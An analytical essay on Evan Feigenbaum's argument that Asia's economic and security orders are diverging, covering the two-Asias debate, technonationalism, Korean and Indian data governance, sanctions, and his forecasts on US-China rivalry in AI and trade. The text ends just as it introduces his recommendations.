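# Evan Feigenbaum on Asian states between American and Chinese technology

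## The argument that Asia's economic and security orders are separating, 2009 to 2016

Most governments in East and Southeast Asia depend on the United States for part of their defence and on China for much of their trade. The rivalry between the two powers now extends to artificial intelligence. A ministry in Seoul or Jakarta that plans AI services in 2026 must choose whose chips to buy, whose models to run and whose data rules to follow, and either power may object to its choices. In late May the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) met in New Delhi and announced joint work on surveillance and critical minerals. Days later in Singapore, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, urged Asian partners to strengthen their collective deterrence, and Beijing accused Washington of bloc politics. Kelkar (2026), in *The Balancing Act*, took the two meetings as a sign that Asian states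 are preparing for a world in which they can fully trust neither power.

Asian states usually hedge, keeping useful ties with both the United States and China so as not to depend wholly on either. Hedging is harder in AI than in most areas of trade because an AI service needs several layers, together called the AI stack. Minerals and chips are at the bottom, followed by data centres and cloud services, then models, then applications. A country can get different layers from different suppliers, but a government that controls one layer can set terms for the others. It does this mainly through export controls, which restrict the sale of named goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. A country that equips its data centres with American chips, for example, also accepts whatever conditions Washington attaches to them.

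Evan Feigenbaum is vice president for studies at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Since 2009, long before AI became a factor, he has argued that Asia's economic order is moving away from the United States while its security order still depends on American power.

### A China specialist in Central Asia

Feigenbaum trained in Chinese politics at Stanford, taught at Harvard and in 2003 published a book on technology and national security in China. According to his official Carnegie Endowment biography, *Evan A. Feigenbaum*, he worked at the State Department from 2001 to 2009. He covered East Asia on the policy planning staff until 2006, then became deputy assistant secretary for Central Asia. From 2007 he held the same rank for South Asia, where he helped secure the last international approvals for the US-India civil nuclear agreement. He was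 later a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, head of the Asia practice at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and vice chairman of the Paulson Institute in Chicago before he joined Carnegie.

Moving between regions shaped Feigenbaum's argument more than the ranks he held. In a 2025 podcast interview, Pacific Polarity's *Evan Feigenbaum*, he called his early self "a very conventional China guy" and said he had changed posts in the same decade that East, South and Central Asia were reconnecting. *Why America No Longer Gets Asia* (Feigenbaum, 2011) describes his 2006 visit to a bazaar on the Kyrgyz-Uzbek border, where nearly a thousand traders had come from Fujian, a Chinese coastal province some 3,000 miles away. Washington had spent almost two decades promoting pipelines to carry Central Asian energy west across the Caspian, but the new ones ran east to China. The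 National Security Council grouped Central Asia with Russia and Ukraine, the State Department grouped it with India, and the Pentagon grouped it with India, China and Japan. Feigenbaum concluded that the American government had organised itself for an Asia that was disappearing.

### How the two orders came apart

The argument begins with the decades after the Second World War, when the United States supported both Asia's security and its economic growth. American alliances and naval forces kept the peace, and countries outside the alliances benefited without contributing. American consumers bought the exports on which Asian economies grew, and American officials wrote many of the trade rules and technical standards. Feigenbaum calls both kinds of support public goods, meaning benefits that reach many countries at once. As long as the United States provided both, a government in Bangkok or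 Seoul had little reason to weigh its defence against its trade.

In his account, Asia's economic order began to separate from its security order with the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. In *A Tale of Two Asias*, Feigenbaum and Manning (2012) recall that Washington bailed out Mexico in 1994 but refused to do the same for Thailand three years later. Asian elites concluded that they needed their own arrangements. Japanese officials proposed an Asian Monetary Fund. It was never created, but the idea helped produce the Chiang Mai Initiative, under which Southeast Asian states, China, Japan and South Korea promise to lend one another currency in an emergency. In 2012 the members pledged to double the initiative's size to $240 billion. The global crisis of 2008 furthered the separation, because weak demand in America and Europe made Asian exporters look to China and to each other.

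*The United States in the New Asia*, a November 2009 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, was the first full statement of the problem. Feigenbaum wrote it with Robert Manning, who had also worked on the State Department's policy planning staff. They faulted Washington for relying on a "hub and spokes" approach, which put the United States at the centre of a set of two-way alliances and gave regional institutions little attention. They also thought that most of those institutions met and issued statements out of ritual and solved nothing.

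The warning about missed meetings concerned trade and finance, where some of the new arrangements did have effects. Feigenbaum's 2011 article gives an example. If Japanese and Korean manufacturers can sell in China free of tariffs while American ones pay the average rate of 9 percent, the American firms lose sales in an import market worth more than $1 trillion, even though no government has acted against the United States. Technical standards can have a similar effect, though less reliably. In 2008 Beijing ordered China Mobile, the country's largest operator, to adopt a home-grown standard for third-generation mobile phones. The standard failed to take hold because the two smaller Chinese operators chose the international ones, but China tried again with the fourth generation.

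The report therefore recommended that Washington turn up, lead, and stop objecting to every Asian body that excluded it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary, *U.S. Influence at Risk in Asia Without More Active Role*. Two years later, in *The United States in the New Asia ... Revisited*, Feigenbaum credited the Obama administration with joining talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact between countries on both sides of the Pacific, and with completing a trade agreement with South Korea. He still found the region's institutions little more functional than before.

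In 2009 Feigenbaum and his co-author had feared that economic integration would leave the United States behind. By October 2012, when *A Tale of Two Asias* appeared in *Foreign Policy*, they were worried about the integration itself. The article divided the region into an Economic Asia and a Security Asia, which it described as "almost completely in collision". Economic Asia was a $19 trillion regional economy that did 53 percent of its trade within the region and increasingly depended on China. Security Asia was the Asia of territorial disputes, nationalism and rearmament, in which every major state except China was moving closer to the United States. Defence spending in China, Japan, India, South Korea and Taiwan had doubled in a decade, to $224 billion.

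The essay's best evidence came from that autumn. A dispute over islands in the East China Sea set off protests in dozens of Chinese cities. Crowds attacked Japanese businesses, Honda and Toyota closed factories, and sales of Japanese cars in China fell by nearly 30 percent in September. Japan and South Korea, American allies that were both threatened by North Korea, could not sign a simple agreement to share intelligence. Yet the essay also reports that China, Japan and South Korea continued talks on a three-way free trade agreement during the same months. "Collision" is a strong word for security disputes that hurt trade while governments continued to integrate.

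The split also posed a dilemma for the United States. If Security Asia prevailed, the United States would be indispensable, but the region would be volatile enough to draw it into a war over shoals it had no claim to. If Economic Asia prevailed, the region would be calmer and richer, but the United States would matter less there. Feigenbaum and Manning doubted that the United States could keep guaranteeing Asia's security indefinitely while its role in the region's economy shrank.

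By 2016 institutions had become central to Feigenbaum's argument. China had just founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender that the United States declined to join. In *The New Asian Order And How America Can Compete*, a lecture to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Feigenbaum (2016) said that some pan-Asian pacts and institutions would persist whatever Washington thought of them. In an article that year for the American Chamber of Commerce in China, he argued that the wish for Asian institutions was older than Chinese power. Malaysia's Mahathir Mohamad had proposed an East Asian economic bloc, and the idea of a monetary fund had come from Japan. The United States and its partners could crush such schemes in the 1990s, but they had less power to do so after 2008, and Asian governments wanted protection against trouble in Western markets. India joined the new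 bank as a founding member despite its deep suspicion of China. Its membership shows a government taking Chinese-led finance without taking China's side, which is hedging in practice, and counts against the view that every Asian institution without America in it is a Chinese instrument.

### Growing and shrinking at once

Feigenbaum's position rests on the distinction between the dollar value of American trade with Asia and the American share of each country's total trade. He and Manning wrote in 2012 that the value was rising but the share was falling, because trade with others was growing faster.

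International Monetary Fund figures in Feigenbaum's 2011 article show that a power's share of a region's trade can fall even as the dollar value of its trade there rises, though the declining power in this case is Russia. In 2000 Russia accounted for 26.7 percent of Central Asia's trade and China for 3.9 percent, or $1.8 billion. By 2008 Russia's share had fallen to 20.4 percent and China's had risen to 15.8 percent, or $30.8 billion. These figures imply that Russia's own trade with the region more than tripled, from about $12 billion to about $40 billion.

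| Share of total trade | 2000 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Central Asia with Russia | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Central Asia with China | 3.9% | 15.8% |

According to the article, China's share of the trade of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, tripled between 2000 and 2009 and overtook the American share, which fell by a third. Among American allies, Feigenbaum pointed to South Korea, which Chinese demand had helped shield from the Western slump, and Australia, which had fought beside the United States in every war since 1918 and had little choice but to sell its coal and bauxite to China.

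He has since extended the claim. In the interview with Pacific Polarity he said that American trade with every country in the region was rising in absolute terms but "declining everywhere in relative terms". He offered no figures, and trade shares that stop in 2009 are weak support for "everywhere". The result also depends on the starting year. Almost any country's share of Asian trade would look poor beside China's if measured from 2000, just before China joined the World Trade Organization. With a later starting year, after China's growth had slowed and American tariffs had begun to redirect supply chains, the result could vary by country.

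Trade shares are a fair guide to whose market a government fears losing, but a much weaker guide to whose technology it can do without. A supplier with a small share of a country's imports may still have strong influence over it if nobody else makes the product. Bauxite, for example, has many possible sellers, while advanced AI chips have very few.

### Acharya's objection and the reply

Amitav Acharya, a scholar of Asian regional institutions, responded to the two-Asias thesis within a few months in *Why Two Asias May be Better Than None*, published in World Politics Review. He saw the same dilemma for Asian governments, which he had summed up as "how to court Washington without hurting Beijing", but was far less alarmed by it. He argued that Asia's economic ties reached well beyond the region and that interdependence and regional institutions helped restrain conflict, so the tension between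 the two orders might benefit the region. He also described China's military strategy as "denial without dominance", an effort to keep others out of its near seas without controlling those seas itself.

Feigenbaum and Manning (2013) replied in January in *The Problem With Two Asias*. Their most convincing point about interdependence is that trade does not automatically prevent conflict. They cited the boycotts of Japanese firms in China and Beijing's apparent restrictions on farm imports from the Philippines during a dispute in the South China Sea. They also recalled Norman Angell, whose 1910 bestseller held that economic ties had made a European war irrational, four years before one began. These examples refute any claim that trade guarantees peace, but they leave open the possibility that trade makes conflict less likely. The free trade talks that survived the autumn of 2012 fit that possibility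 rather well.

They did not really answer the objection about Asia's links to the wider world. They repeated that 53 percent of Asian trade was intraregional, but trade statistics count a component each time it crosses a border. A screen shipped from South Korea to China for assembly counts as trade within Asia, even if the finished phone is sold in Ohio. Asian countries could therefore have a high share of intraregional trade and still rely heavily on American buyers, which was close to Acharya's point.

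They answered that no institution had taken collective action on Asia's most urgent problems. This is hard to dispute for security, because the ASEAN Regional Forum, the region's main security body, kept Korea, Taiwan and the maritime claims largely off its agenda. The Chiang Mai Initiative is at least a partial exception in finance, and they had themselves described it growing during the island disputes.

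They rejected the idea of "denial without dominance" on the grounds that a China able to keep the US Navy out would by definition be dominant. That doesn't follow, because a state can make waters too dangerous for a rival's fleet without being able to control them itself. The behaviour of China's neighbours gave them a better argument. Whatever Beijing intended, these states were not reassured, and they were giving American forces access in ways that had been unimaginable when the two men were in government.

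Feigenbaum and Manning gave their thinnest reply to Acharya's most interesting claim, that the split might benefit the region. They said they found it difficult to understand how it could. Yet a government that hedges may well gain when two large powers compete for its favour, provided that neither forces it to choose. Feigenbaum seems to have moved some way towards this view. In 2025 his interviewers at Pacific Polarity attributed to him a recent argument that some Asian countries stood to benefit from the rivalry.

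About three years after the original essay, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, criticized it on different grounds. *Economic and military power in Asia* argued that the two Asias had almost merged. Feigenbaum and Manning had feared that nationalism would interrupt trade, but ECFR saw trade and investment continuing to grow while governments turned them into tools of strategy, as China was doing with its new Silk Road projects. Those governments wanted a mutual dependence in which the other side needed them more than they needed it.

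This objection goes deeper than Acharya's, because it questions whether there are two orders to separate. Feigenbaum moved partway toward this view in 2016. He observed that China's foreign and economic policies were converging and that the export of capital had become an extension of its diplomacy. He also wrote that economics and security "in some instances, may collide", which was much milder than his wording in 2012. He still kept the division, with the United States at the centre of Security Asia and China as a main engine of Economic Asia. A semiconductor or a telephone network does not fit neatly into either, because it is both an ordinary traded good and a military concern.

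## Technology becomes a security matter and Asian states write their own rules, 2019 to 2022

In November 2019, Feigenbaum turned to goods with both commercial and military uses. *In Asia, Disruptive Technonationalism Returns* (Feigenbaum, 2019) described the spread of technonationalism, the belief that technology and industry are matters of national security and that the state should steer them. Three weeks earlier, US Vice President Mike Pence had said that Beijing had "smashed the barriers between civilian and military technological domains", but denied that Washington wanted to separate the American and Chinese economies. Feigenbaum called this a flat contradiction. He reasoned that if China puts all technology to military use, the United States should not want any capital, people, hardware or software to help it. The contradiction is less complete than he claimed, because a government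 can believe that a rival exploits every technology and still restrict only the most dangerous ones.

### From spinoff to spin on

In Feigenbaum's account, weapons programmes produced the basic technologies of the 1940s to the 1960s, among them British radar, German rockets, and American atomic bombs and computers. Industry then found civilian uses for them, a process he calls "spinoff". Because governments paid for the research, they had a large say in what came of it. Even Silicon Valley owed much of its early growth to military electronics contracts.

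From the 1960s, the flow of technology from military to commercial uses reversed, and commercial microelectronics began to drive advances in weapons, a pattern Feigenbaum calls "spin on". Hardware production and research also spread across borders. As an example of cross-border research, he cites the AI laboratory that Google opened in Beijing in 2017 to work with its laboratories in the United States, Canada and Europe.

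These changes made technology more commercial and international, but they also gave governments a reason to get involved again. An army that relies on commercial chips has to care about the companies and foreign factories that make them. AI adds to the concern because the same hardware and software may transform industry and defence at once. China had long bought, copied or stolen foreign technology. In the decade before the essay, Feigenbaum wrote, Beijing also began to demand technology transfer as a condition of doing business, buy foreign companies, and invest more at home, drawing on models that included German and Japanese industrial plans.

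He set out the new attitude as answers to six questions.

| Question | One of Feigenbaum's examples |
|---|---|
| What technologies will shape the future? | Many governments now name AI, 5G, quantum computing and biotechnology |
| Who should make them? | "We" should, so training Chinese students in advanced engineering has become contentious in the United States |
| Where? | Beijing wants production in China, and Washington wants to redirect supply chains |
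| When? | China aims to prevail in AI by 2030 |
| Why at home? | The Pentagon tells Silicon Valley that the supply of chips is a security matter |
| How can a country be secure? | Washington tries to block 5G exports that would let Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, set the default standard |

Smaller powers face the same questions with fewer ways to answer them. South Korea could aim to make its hydrogen standards the global default by 2030, but it could not decide alone who would make every technology it needed.

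Feigenbaum thought that security was "bleeding back into economics", although policymakers had long assumed that economic integration would soften security competition. Integration had left the United States and China dependent on each other's suppliers, researchers and investors, and as their rivalry grew, officials in both capitals came to see this dependence as a danger. They responded with indigenization, the replacement of foreign technology with domestic technology, and tried to spread their own engineering standards abroad. Such policies interrupt the movement of people, capital and technology even when trade is profitable for both sides. The essay gives no figures for these flows, so it is better evidence of what governments wanted than of how much had changed. It also blurs the distinction Feigenbaum and Manning made in 2012 between Economic Asia and Security Asia.

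### Trade rules without Washington or Beijing

In *Asia's Future Beyond U.S.-China Competition* (Feigenbaum, 2020), Feigenbaum expected Asia to have shifting coalitions and a "discombobulated patchwork" of rules. He rejected the forecast that the region would split into American and Chinese spheres, even though both powers were pulling technology back behind their borders. He thought Asian governments would start from a task, such as trade, data or public health, and work with whoever was useful for it, whereas Cold War blocs had fixed their membership before their tasks.

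His main example came from trade. During the 2015 talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, President Barack Obama warned, "If we don't write the rules, China will." The United States withdrew in 2017, and the other eleven members completed the agreement without the United States or China, as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP).

The eleven governments, however, kept most of a text that American negotiators had helped to write. Nohyoung Park, a law professor at Korea University, discusses the digital chapters in *The Korean Way With Data* (Feigenbaum, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), a Carnegie volume that Feigenbaum edited with the technology scholar Michael Nelson. Park describes the United States as the driving force behind the original pact's fairly free digital rules, and China as the driving force behind the more restrictive rules of the Regional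 Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), the other large Asian trade agreement. The two powers Obama named therefore shaped much of both sets of rules, though neither belongs to the CPTPP.

Two months after Feigenbaum wrote, fifteen countries signed RCEP: the ten then in ASEAN, plus Australia, China, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. India had already left the talks. The agreement covers data localization, meaning rules that require companies to store or process data in the country where they collected it. As Park explains, a member may not make local computing facilities a condition of doing business. But it may depart from that rule for a legitimate public policy aim if it considers this necessary. It may also do so to protect its essential security interests, and other members cannot dispute that judgment. A government determined to keep data in the country can therefore do so without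 breaching the agreement.

In 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), a smaller pact that deals only with digital matters. South Korea joined in 2024. The agreement covers practical subjects such as electronic invoices and digital identities. On AI, members agree only to endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks, which commits them to very little.

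The CPTPP has since grown to twelve members. The UK government's *Joint ministerial statement on Costa Rica's accession process to the CPTPP* (2026) lists them as Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. In November 2026 they agreed to open accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026). This interest supports Feigenbaum's view that such a pact can attract members without a great power inside it. But only five of the twelve are in Asia, and South Korea and India are not members. China and Taiwan have also applied, according to La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan*. If China joined, Feigenbaum's best example of rules made without either power would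 become another agreement that includes China and excludes the United States.

Feigenbaum also claimed that Chinese pressure on neighbours had produced "few tangible results", but his own evidence is mixed. Beijing punished South Korean firms after Seoul agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system. Seoul still deployed one battery but later agreed not to deploy others, a tangible though limited result for Beijing.

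### A Korean permit for map data

In 2020 Feigenbaum named data governance as an area where Asian states might set their own terms, and the Carnegie volumes examined it country by country. The 2021 volume covers online authentication, cyber defence and data localization in South Korea. *Data Governance, Asian Alternatives* (Feigenbaum and Nelson, 2022) compares South Korea with India. Korean and Indian specialists wrote the country studies. In their introductions, Feigenbaum and Nelson denied that the world was dividing into a Chinese sphere and a democratic one centred on the West. They pointed to the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, where Japan's prime minister, Abe Shinzo, promoted an initiative on the free flow of data. India and Indonesia, two democracies that Washington regards as partners, refused to sign it.

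South Korea's rules on map data have worked against Google. Park writes that the country's spatial data law bars anyone from taking the results of a basic land survey abroad if this is likely to harm national security. A consultative body can allow an exception after weighing the risk. Google wanted detailed survey data for its navigation services, but Seoul refused in 2007 and again in 2016 because the maps might expose military sites. American officials complained that no other significant market had such restrictions.

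South Korea had no general ban on exporting location data. Officials judged each application to export this one sensitive type of data, and companies could invoke a known legal test. This approach differs from American practice, which generally lets data cross borders freely, and from China's broad localization requirements and close monitoring of domestic data. But by 2021 Seoul had not approved a single application, so in practice the system differed little from a ban.

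Other parts of the Korean model, a path between Washington and Beijing, drew on European rules and were less distinctive than the editors' phrase "third way" suggests. Park shows that South Korea borrowed concepts from the European Union's data protection law and designed its privacy regulator to meet European criteria. It sought a formal EU finding that its protections were adequate so that personal data could flow in from Europe. Ministries also disagreed at times about the direction. Diplomats negotiated for freer data flows while security agencies blocked map exports, which the editors called "multiple-policy disorder".

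Seoul has since loosened both sets of rules. Park's contribution to ITIF's *US-ROK Data Policy* (2024) describes 2023 amendments to the privacy law that made cross-border transfers easier. The change on maps came during trade negotiations with Washington. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet* of November 2025 records a commitment to facilitate cross-border transfers of data, including location data. Days later, ITIF's *US-South Korea Pact Pressures Approval of Google's High-Precision Map Transfer* (2025) cited Korean press reports that the deal was influencing the map review.

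*Google clears key map security checks in Korea* (Jie, 2026) reports that Seoul conditionally approved the export of maps at a scale of 1:5,000 on 27 February 2026, ending a 19-year standoff. Google had to remove latitude and longitude coordinates for South Korean territory from its global map services, and it built a control that blocks any application update containing restricted locations. The Straits Times' *South Korea says Google has removed Korean coordinates from maps* (2026) adds that Google must delete Street View images of military and security sites and get security-processed imagery from domestic partners. TMAP Mobility, a Korean navigation company, will process the base map on servers in South Korea. The government confirmed in November that Google had carried out the main measures, and it can suspend or revoke the permit for serious breaches.

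American pressure probably helped to end the refusals, though the timing alone does not prove it. Seoul still obtained changes to a global product and kept the processing in South Korea. The permit gave Seoul bargaining power but did not make it independent of American technology.

### India's account aggregators

India's mechanism deals with the more ordinary problem of proving that one can repay a loan when banks, insurers and pension funds hold the evidence in separate systems. In their chapter on India's approach in the 2022 volume, Rahul Matthan and Shreya Ramann describe applicants gathering printouts, getting them notarized and handing them in. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, issued rules in 2016 that created a new kind of company, the account aggregator, to carry consent and records between institutions.

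The process has five steps:

1. The customer enrols with an aggregator and lists the institutions where they have accounts. The aggregator creates links to those institutions but cannot see what is in the accounts.
2. A lender sends the aggregator a request in a standard machine-readable form. The form states which records the lender wants, why it wants them and how long it will keep them.
3. The aggregator forwards the request to the customer, who can accept or refuse.
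4. If the customer accepts, the aggregator sends a digitally signed request to the bank that holds the records.
5. The bank checks the approval and sends the records to the lender through the aggregator, in encrypted form that the aggregator cannot read.

The customer can later withdraw consent. Indian officials call the wider design the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, which has the same initials as the trade pact but is unrelated to it.

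Matthan and Ramann contrast this design with the United States, which has no all-purpose federal data protection law and takes a hands-off approach. In India the state designed a common procedure and private companies run it. Unlike China's approach, the Indian system lets customers control each transfer of their bank records by requiring their approval, and it hides the records from the intermediary. Yet the same government also pressed for data localization, partly to give police easier access to data. Feigenbaum and Nelson observe that law enforcement arguments often prevail in India, while national security carries more weight in South Korea.

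By August 2022 the central bank had licensed six aggregators, five of which had launched mobile applications, and the system had fulfilled more than a million consent requests. That was a small start in a country with over 750 million smartphone users. The government had just withdrawn its data protection bill, so the aggregators worked under the central bank's rules without a comprehensive privacy law. In 2023 Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which recognizes consent managers, intermediaries that do for personal data in general what aggregators do for financial records. The act also allows transfers abroad unless the government restricts them to a particular country, which is looser than the localization rules in the earlier bills.

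### What data rules cannot supply

Google accepted Seoul's conditions because it wanted detailed Korean survey data and South Korea controlled the supply. India has a similar advantage in payments. Amazon, Google and Walmart use its Unified Payments Interface, a shared network that handled 5.9 billion transactions in June 2022, to reach Indian customers' bank accounts. Control over local records helps a government most at the top of the AI stack, where applications for hospitals and banks need those records. It helps much less when the government needs advanced chips or frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time.

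Feigenbaum and Nelson gave part of the reason when they rejected the slogan that data is the new oil. They preferred to compare data to air or water, because anyone can copy it and use it again. If they are right, a country gains little power over foreign AI developers by hoarding its data, since those developers can usually find other data to train on. Chips are much more like oil, because two buyers cannot both own the same chip and a supplier can refuse to sell.

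In one example from the 2020 essay, Washington used export controls to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from selling to a subsidiary of Huawei. TSMC is one of the most important manufacturers in the world, but American rules still restricted whom it could supply, and no Taiwanese data law would have changed that.

The Carnegie editors recognized a version of the problem in cloud computing. They preferred South Korea's policy of encouraging hundreds of companies to find uses for data, and thought it worked best when those companies could rent storage and machine learning tools from cloud providers. But they noted that many of these services come from American or Chinese companies. State support does not guarantee a domestic alternative. In their chapter for Feigenbaum and colleagues, Jang GyeHyun and Lim Jong-in recall that the Korean government promoted and generously funded WiBro, a wireless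 broadband technology that lost to LTE, the rival fourth-generation standard.

South Korea now faces the same difficulty in AI. Its action plan for 2026 to 2028 would let developers train models on personal data without disguising people's identities, but only on private cloud services with servers in the country. ITIF's *Why Korea Should Rethink Data Localization to Become an AI Powerhouse* (2026) argues that this would cut developers off from computing power abroad and raise their costs, and that encryption and access controls could protect the data wherever it is. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours open data flows, does not estimate the cost, and Seoul may decide that tighter control is worth the expense. The rule does not specify whose chips the servers must use.

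## Feigenbaum's forecasts and advice to Washington, 2023 to 2026

American export controls could stop a Taiwanese company from supplying a Chinese one, and by 2023 China had written laws with a similar reach. In *What China Has Learned From the Ukraine War*, Feigenbaum and Szubin (2023) described how Beijing went from condemning sanctions to copying them. Adam Szubin had spent nine years running the US Treasury office that administers sanctions.

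### Two sets of sanctions

For years Beijing objected to sanctions without United Nations approval while quietly imposing its own. In 2017, after South Korea deployed the THAAD missile defence system, Chinese authorities closed 90 supermarkets belonging to Lotte, a Korean conglomerate, ostensibly for fire safety, and told travel companies to cut group tours. Feigenbaum and Szubin cite an estimate that South Korea lost $5.1 billion in revenue. Because Beijing never admitted to imposing sanctions, it could tighten or ease the pressure without explanation.

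From 2020, China openly adopted the American tools. Its foreign ministry froze the assets of foreign officials who criticized China's conduct in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and barred them from the country. Its commerce ministry created an Unreliable Entities List, much like the US Commerce Department's Entity List, to cut named companies off from Chinese goods and investment. A 2021 law let officials punish foreigners who support measures Beijing considers harmful to China's sovereignty, security or development. According to the two authors, the law also made it a crime to implement foreign sanctions in China.

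A company from a third country may then be unable to obey both powers. Suppose Washington sanctions a Chinese official who banks with the Hong Kong branch of a Singaporean lender. The bank risks American penalties if it keeps the account, but closing it may break Hong Kong's national security law. Feigenbaum told Pacific Polarity that this law forbids companies to implement foreign sanctions. In early 2023 Beijing was still enforcing the new laws cautiously to avoid scaring off Western business, and the conflict was more a risk than a daily problem for companies.

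Feigenbaum and Szubin thought China's main weakness was its lack of partners. Sanctions hurt Russia because Europe, Japan, South Korea and others joined them, and Australia and Lithuania withstood Chinese pressure with help from friendly countries. They concluded that partnerships were Washington's most valuable economic weapon.

### Control, indigenization and Shenzhen

Feigenbaum gave the Pacific Polarity interview in June 2025, just after American and Chinese negotiators had met in London over tariffs and rare earths. He described an American impulse to control technology and a Chinese impulse to indigenize it. He said the technology China wants to buy now barely overlaps with what the United States will let it have. The two impulses probably reinforce each other, since every new control gives Beijing another reason to make the product at home.

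He also thought Washington had overestimated its leverage. China supplies rare earth magnets, but also more ordinary goods such as printed circuit boards, and customers need time to find other sources. Some of China's leverage works only once, because buyers diversify after the first shock. He called the dependence on Chinese minerals "more of a short-term problem than a forever problem", but in November 2026 rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

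His main example of Chinese strength is Shenzhen, the electronics centre next to Hong Kong. A company there can build a prototype, manufacture it, change the design and repeat the process quickly within a small area. A rival city would need the whole network of suppliers, not just a new factory, to match that speed. Many of the factories that have left China for Southeast Asia belong to Chinese companies, which bring their multinational partners with them. China has also learned to combine hardware with software, as in DJI's drones. Taiwan, he said, excels at hardware but has had less success combining it with software.

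He gave no figures for these claims, and the argument fits drones and electric cars better than AI chips. He described Chinese semiconductors as "not so successful". American controls therefore apply to a part of the AI stack where Shenzhen's speed probably helps least.

### The forecasts of January 2025

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Forbes published Feigenbaum's *Asian Governments And Markets Face A Strategic Whirlwind From Trump* (2025). It contained five forecasts, some of which have proved much more accurate than others.

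Feigenbaum's broadest forecast was that American centrality would keep receding, so that by 2029 the Asia-Pacific would be more Asian and less Pacific. Trump's tariffs pushed in that direction, and they dramatically changed the course of American engagement with Asia in 2025, according to an article in The Japan Times. Japan, however, still treats Washington as central and is willing to pay heavily to stay close to it. It reaffirmed a promise of $550 billion in investment and financing for the United States even after the Supreme Court had struck down Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, according to *Indo-Pacific perspectives on the prospect of a US-China G2*, a Brookings Institution collection introduced by Hass, Kim and Solís.

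Feigenbaum also predicted that fear of China would not produce an American-led coalition against it. He pointed to Vietnam, where Chinese investment had tripled in a decade even though the two countries fought a war in 1979. Later events mostly support his prediction. In 2025 Indonesia decided to buy 42 Chinese fighter jets, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made his first visit to China in seven years, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Security ties among China's rivals did grow. An agreement on troop visits between Japan and the Philippines took effect, and Trump's trip to Asia in November 2026 included a Quad leaders' meeting, according to Simoneau (2026), in *Experts React*. But these events are a weak test of the forecast, because Trump spent 2026 courting Xi Jinping and had already put tariffs on the partners such a coalition would need.

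Feigenbaum expected America's allies to have weak governments and divided strategies. He correctly predicted that South Korea would soon elect Lee Jae-myung, and he rightly doubted that Ishiba Shigeru's minority government in Japan was secure. He also expected Australia's Labor government to lose its majority in 2025, but it won comfortably. It is harder to judge whether the allies are more divided. Roy (2026), in *Trump-Xi summit leaves Japan and South Korea feeling like bargaining chips*, found that Japan and South Korea both feared abandonment, which could bring them closer together.

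The essay treated India as the exception, the country with the most to gain from Trump, and this forecast was badly wrong. Feigenbaum had foreseen friction over visas and trade, and had warned that a new American technonationalism might slow the flow of technology, including AI, to India. Seven months later he wrote *Donald Trump Risks Tanking Twenty-Five Years of U.S.-India Relations* (Feigenbaum, 2025). By then Trump had imposed a 25 percent tariff, threatened to add a penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil, and received Pakistan's army chief at the White House within weeks of a terrorist attack on India. The tariff soon reached 50 percent. Feigenbaum's list of grievances included technonationalism, but disputes over oil, Pakistan and trade caused most of the damage to relations.

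He blamed domestic politics. For two decades both governments had kept quarrels about third countries, such as India's ties with Russia and America's with Pakistan, out of their relationship, and the main parties in both countries had supported that relationship. The oil penalty broke that understanding and made the United States an issue in Indian party politics. When others argued that the dense links between American and Indian companies and engineers would hold the relationship together, he replied that America's links with China had been much deeper and had broken down in a few years. In a radio interview that August, KSJD's *How India-U.S. relations are shifting* (2025), he said trust was "largely gone".

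In February 2026 the two governments announced a deal that cut the tariff to 18 percent, slightly below the rate most Southeast Asian exporters faced. Feigenbaum (2026), in *The Trump-Modi Trade Deal Won't Magically Restore U.S.-India Trust*, welcomed the cut but feared that the dispute had greatly limited how much trust the two countries could build. He doubted that India would buy $500 billion of American goods and services any time soon, when it had bought about $83 billion in 2024. He also doubted that a tariff one or two percentage points lower would draw manufacturers away from Southeast Asia, whose factories were better connected to regional suppliers.

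Feigenbaum predicted that the United States and China would both put pressure on businesses as their rivalry turned into open hostility. China did restrict exports of critical minerals, as he had predicted, and an American rule further limiting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But he had also expected formal dialogue to lapse, leaving little to stop a crisis from getting worse. Instead, the two presidents met three times in 2026. Their September meeting advanced new mechanisms for trade and investment and launched a bilateral dialogue on AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

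### What he would have Washington do

Richard Armitage, deputy secretary of state when Feigenbaum worked at the State Department, used to say that getting China policy right depended on getting Asia policy right. Feigenbaum thinks administrations of both parties have reversed this and now derive their Asia policy from competition with China. They treat technology, investment and exchanges between people as security matters, which is not how Malaysia sees them. Even Vietnam, which wants American help against outside threats, buys Chinese surveillance equipment and works with Beijing on internal policing.

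Feigenbaum found another example in the American war with Iran in 2026. *In Its Iran War Debate, Washington Has Lost the Plot in Asia* (Feigenbaum, 2026) appeared five weeks into the fighting. Washington was debating whether the war had weakened China, while Vietnam was rationing jet fuel and Indonesia was considering cutting a day from its free meals programme to save $2 billion. Trump told Asia's energy importers that the Strait of Hormuz was now their problem. Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines, an American treaty ally, responded by seeking their own terms with Iran for passage.

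Feigenbaum has never set out his advice as a single programme, but five recommendations recur in his interviews and commentaries:

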